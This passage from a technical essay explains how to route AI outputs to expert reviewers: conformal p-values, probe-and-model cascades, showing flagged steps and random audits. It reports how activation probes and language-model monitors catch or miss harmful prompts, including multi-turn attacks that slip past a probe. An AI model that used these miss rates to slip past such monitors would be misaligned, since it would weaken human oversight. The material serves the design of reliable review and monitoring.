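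- The builder must fit the score on other data. Outputs used to fit the average and covariance lie closer to that average than new outputs do, which makes correct new outputs look too extreme.
- Good outputs must be independent of one another and of the reference set. Ten attempts at the same problem are not.

Even when all of these hold, the limit applies only on average over possible reference sets, and a team usually has just one. With 100 reference outputs, a cut-off meant to flag 10% of good outputs can easily flag more than 15%. With 1,600, a cut-off meant to flag 1% can still flag more than 1.5%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference outputs, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so the example queue would need about 8,500 reference outputs instead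 of 1,851.

The procedure limits flags on outputs that resemble the reference set, not flags on correct outputs, so a valid proof by an unfamiliar method counts as a true discovery. A related method, conformal selection, bases the limit on a property such as whether an output is wrong. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) credits Jin and Candès with proposing it in 2023. Conformal selection tests whether an unobserved outcome meets a chosen condition, so the builder needs examples with known outcomes.

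A team can also limit the share of errors among the outputs that nobody reads. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) does this for labels produced by AI. On a set of programming problems, its method accepted every answer from one highly accurate model. A method can meet such a limit without being able to detect errors. In the example queue, accepting all 100,000 outputs unread would let all 1,000 errors through and still meet a 5% limit, because the error share is only 1%.

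### A second model before the expert

A cascade settles clear cases with a score that takes little compute and passes uncertain ones to a stronger model that takes more. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested a cascade in which a probe scored every user conversation and a second language model scored those closest to the median probe score. The final score for these conversations was the average of the probe's score and the second model's.

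The cascade typically matched the second model's performance at a half to a third of the cost. For instance, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task did as well when the cascade used it on 40% of conversations as when it was used alone on all of them. Adding a second model improved the result even when that model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Adding the probe to the strongest model, Llama 3.3 70B, saved money but did not improve on that model's best performance.

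Routing by the median suited these tests because half of the conversations were high-stakes. When errors are rare, the median output is almost certainly correct. In the bell-curve example, the 10,000 outputs closest to the median contain about 5 of the 1,000 errors, while the 10,000 top-ranked outputs contain about 880. A cascade for rare errors should therefore send the top-ranked outputs to the second model.

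Kramár and colleagues used two cut-offs instead. Their cascade cleared prompts with probe scores below the lower one, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to a Gemini model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost, presumably at a setting that used Flash less often or mostly on short prompts. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. Most of the error bars overlap, so these differences are uncertain. The weighted error again counts false alarms on ordinary traffic far more heavily than missed attacks, so a review team that cares more about missed errors would choose different cut-offs.

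Both studies monitored what users wrote, and neither included a final human review. In a review queue, the second model could check the top 5,000 outputs and pass on only those it classifies as wrong. With the bell-curve scores, these 5,000 contain about 780 errors. If the second model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs, it passes on about 910 outputs. A random 500 of those contain about 380 errors, compared with 330 in the top 500 of the first ranking alone. If correct but unusual outputs fill the first ranking's top 500, the second model raises the number of errors among the 500 outputs read from zero to about 380. This assumes that the second model doesn't misjudge the same outputs that the first ranking misplaces. The second model can't catch the roughly 220 errors ranked below 5,000 because it doesn't check those outputs.

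Adding a second signal to the probe doesn't necessarily help. Wang used part of the review budget for answers that looked uncertain from the model's token probabilities and its own judgement, and the rest for those the probe ranked highest. At a 20% budget, this caught 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe alone, which is within the margin of uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned split gave 80% of the budget to the uncertain answers and caught only 16% of the errors that the model repeated with confidence, compared with 26% for the probe.

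*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) applies the idea to legal work. An automated judge clears answers with a perfect correctness score and a relevance score of at least 0.80 or 0.85, depending on the dataset, and lawyers review the rest. The paper estimates how much time this could save. A full comparison would also count the errors the judge misses, since a judge that cleared every answer would save the most time.

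### Showing one step or the whole output

Experts could check more outputs if they saw only the flagged step in each. Suppose a whole output takes an hour to read and a flagged step with its surrounding lines takes five minutes. In the bell-curve example, experts would spend 500 hours reading the top 500 outputs and find up to 330 errors. In about 480 hours, they could instead read one step from each of the 5,750 flagged outputs, 800 of which contain errors. They would find more errors this way if they recognized at least 42% of those 800.

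An expert can recognize an error this way only if the program selects the right step and the mistake is visible there. The program may select the wrong step too often for this to work. SOAP, which used mean step vectors to find the decisive step in an agent's record, picked the right one in only 23% to 48% of failed runs.

Many errors also look correct in isolation. In Wang's tests, 27% to 38% of the confident errors were selection errors, in which the model's reasoning omitted a figure it needed, for instance because it used the wrong year. The calculation may be flawless, so a reviewer who sees it without the filing has no reason to object.

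Kramár and colleagues' tests included attacks that become malicious only over several turns of a conversation. Their probe that scores ten-token windows missed 26% of these attacks and 9% of short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the entire conversation, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 9% of the short ones. It also wrongly flagged 20% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe, so more context didn't improve every result. The probe and the language model differ in many ways besides context, and neither comparison involved human readers.

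A reasonable compromise is to show the expert the whole output, opened at the flagged step, along with the definitions, assumptions and source passages that step relies on. The expert can confirm an obvious mistake in minutes and read further if the step looks correct. A correct step should count as evidence only about that step. If the expert marks the whole output as correct after reading five lines, an output with an error elsewhere will be recorded as correct in the data the builder later uses for calibration.

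### Random audits

Experts who read only the top of the queue can't tell how many errors they missed. In the bell-curve example, they find 330 errors in 500 outputs, and the other 670 remain among the 99,500 that nobody read. They could have found the same 330 whether the detector missed 70 errors or 7,000. To estimate the number missed, someone has to read a random sample of the lower-ranked outputs.

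A random audit is inefficient when errors are rare. Suppose the team uses 100 of its 500 expert readings to audit a random sample of the remaining outputs. The top 400 outputs contain about 287 errors, so the team finds about 43 fewer than it would without the audit. The unread remainder has an error rate of 0.72%, so a sample of 100 contains no errors about half the time. If the sample contains none, the error rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence, which would mean nearly 3,000 missed errors.

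Audits become more informative when a team combines them over time. After ten such batches, the team would have 1,000 random readings and find about seven errors. That gives a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 1.4%, or 280 to 1,440 missed errors per batch. The range is still wide, but the team could use it to identify a detector that misses several thousand errors per batch.

A team can learn more from the same number of readings by sampling some groups more heavily, such as long outputs or those just below the cut-off. It must then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the team reads one in 50 long outputs and one in 1,000 short ones, each error found in a long output counts as 50 errors, and each error found in a short one counts as 1,000. Wang used this kind of weighting because he had resampled answers for every wrong response but only for some of the correct ones.

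Ratings from a language model can also reduce the number of expert readings needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting a model's ratings for many outputs and expert ratings for a carefully designed subsample. In a simple version, suppose the model judges 0.5% of the unread outputs to be wrong. In a random sample that experts also read, the model judges 0.4% to be wrong and the experts 0.7%. Adding the 0.3-point difference to the model's 0.5% gives an estimate of 0.8%. The number of expert readings saved depends on how well the model's ratings predict the experts' ratings. If the two are unrelated, the model's ratings save none. The estimate of the difference will also be imprecise if the sample contains very few errors.

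The audit also supplies correct outputs for the reference set. The outputs that experts clear at the top of the queue can't replace these, because they ranked there for looking unusual. In the example, the top 400 would add 113 correct outputs, nearly all from the tail of the distribution. A reference set built mainly from such outputs would make unusual outputs look ordinary and raise the p-values of real errors.
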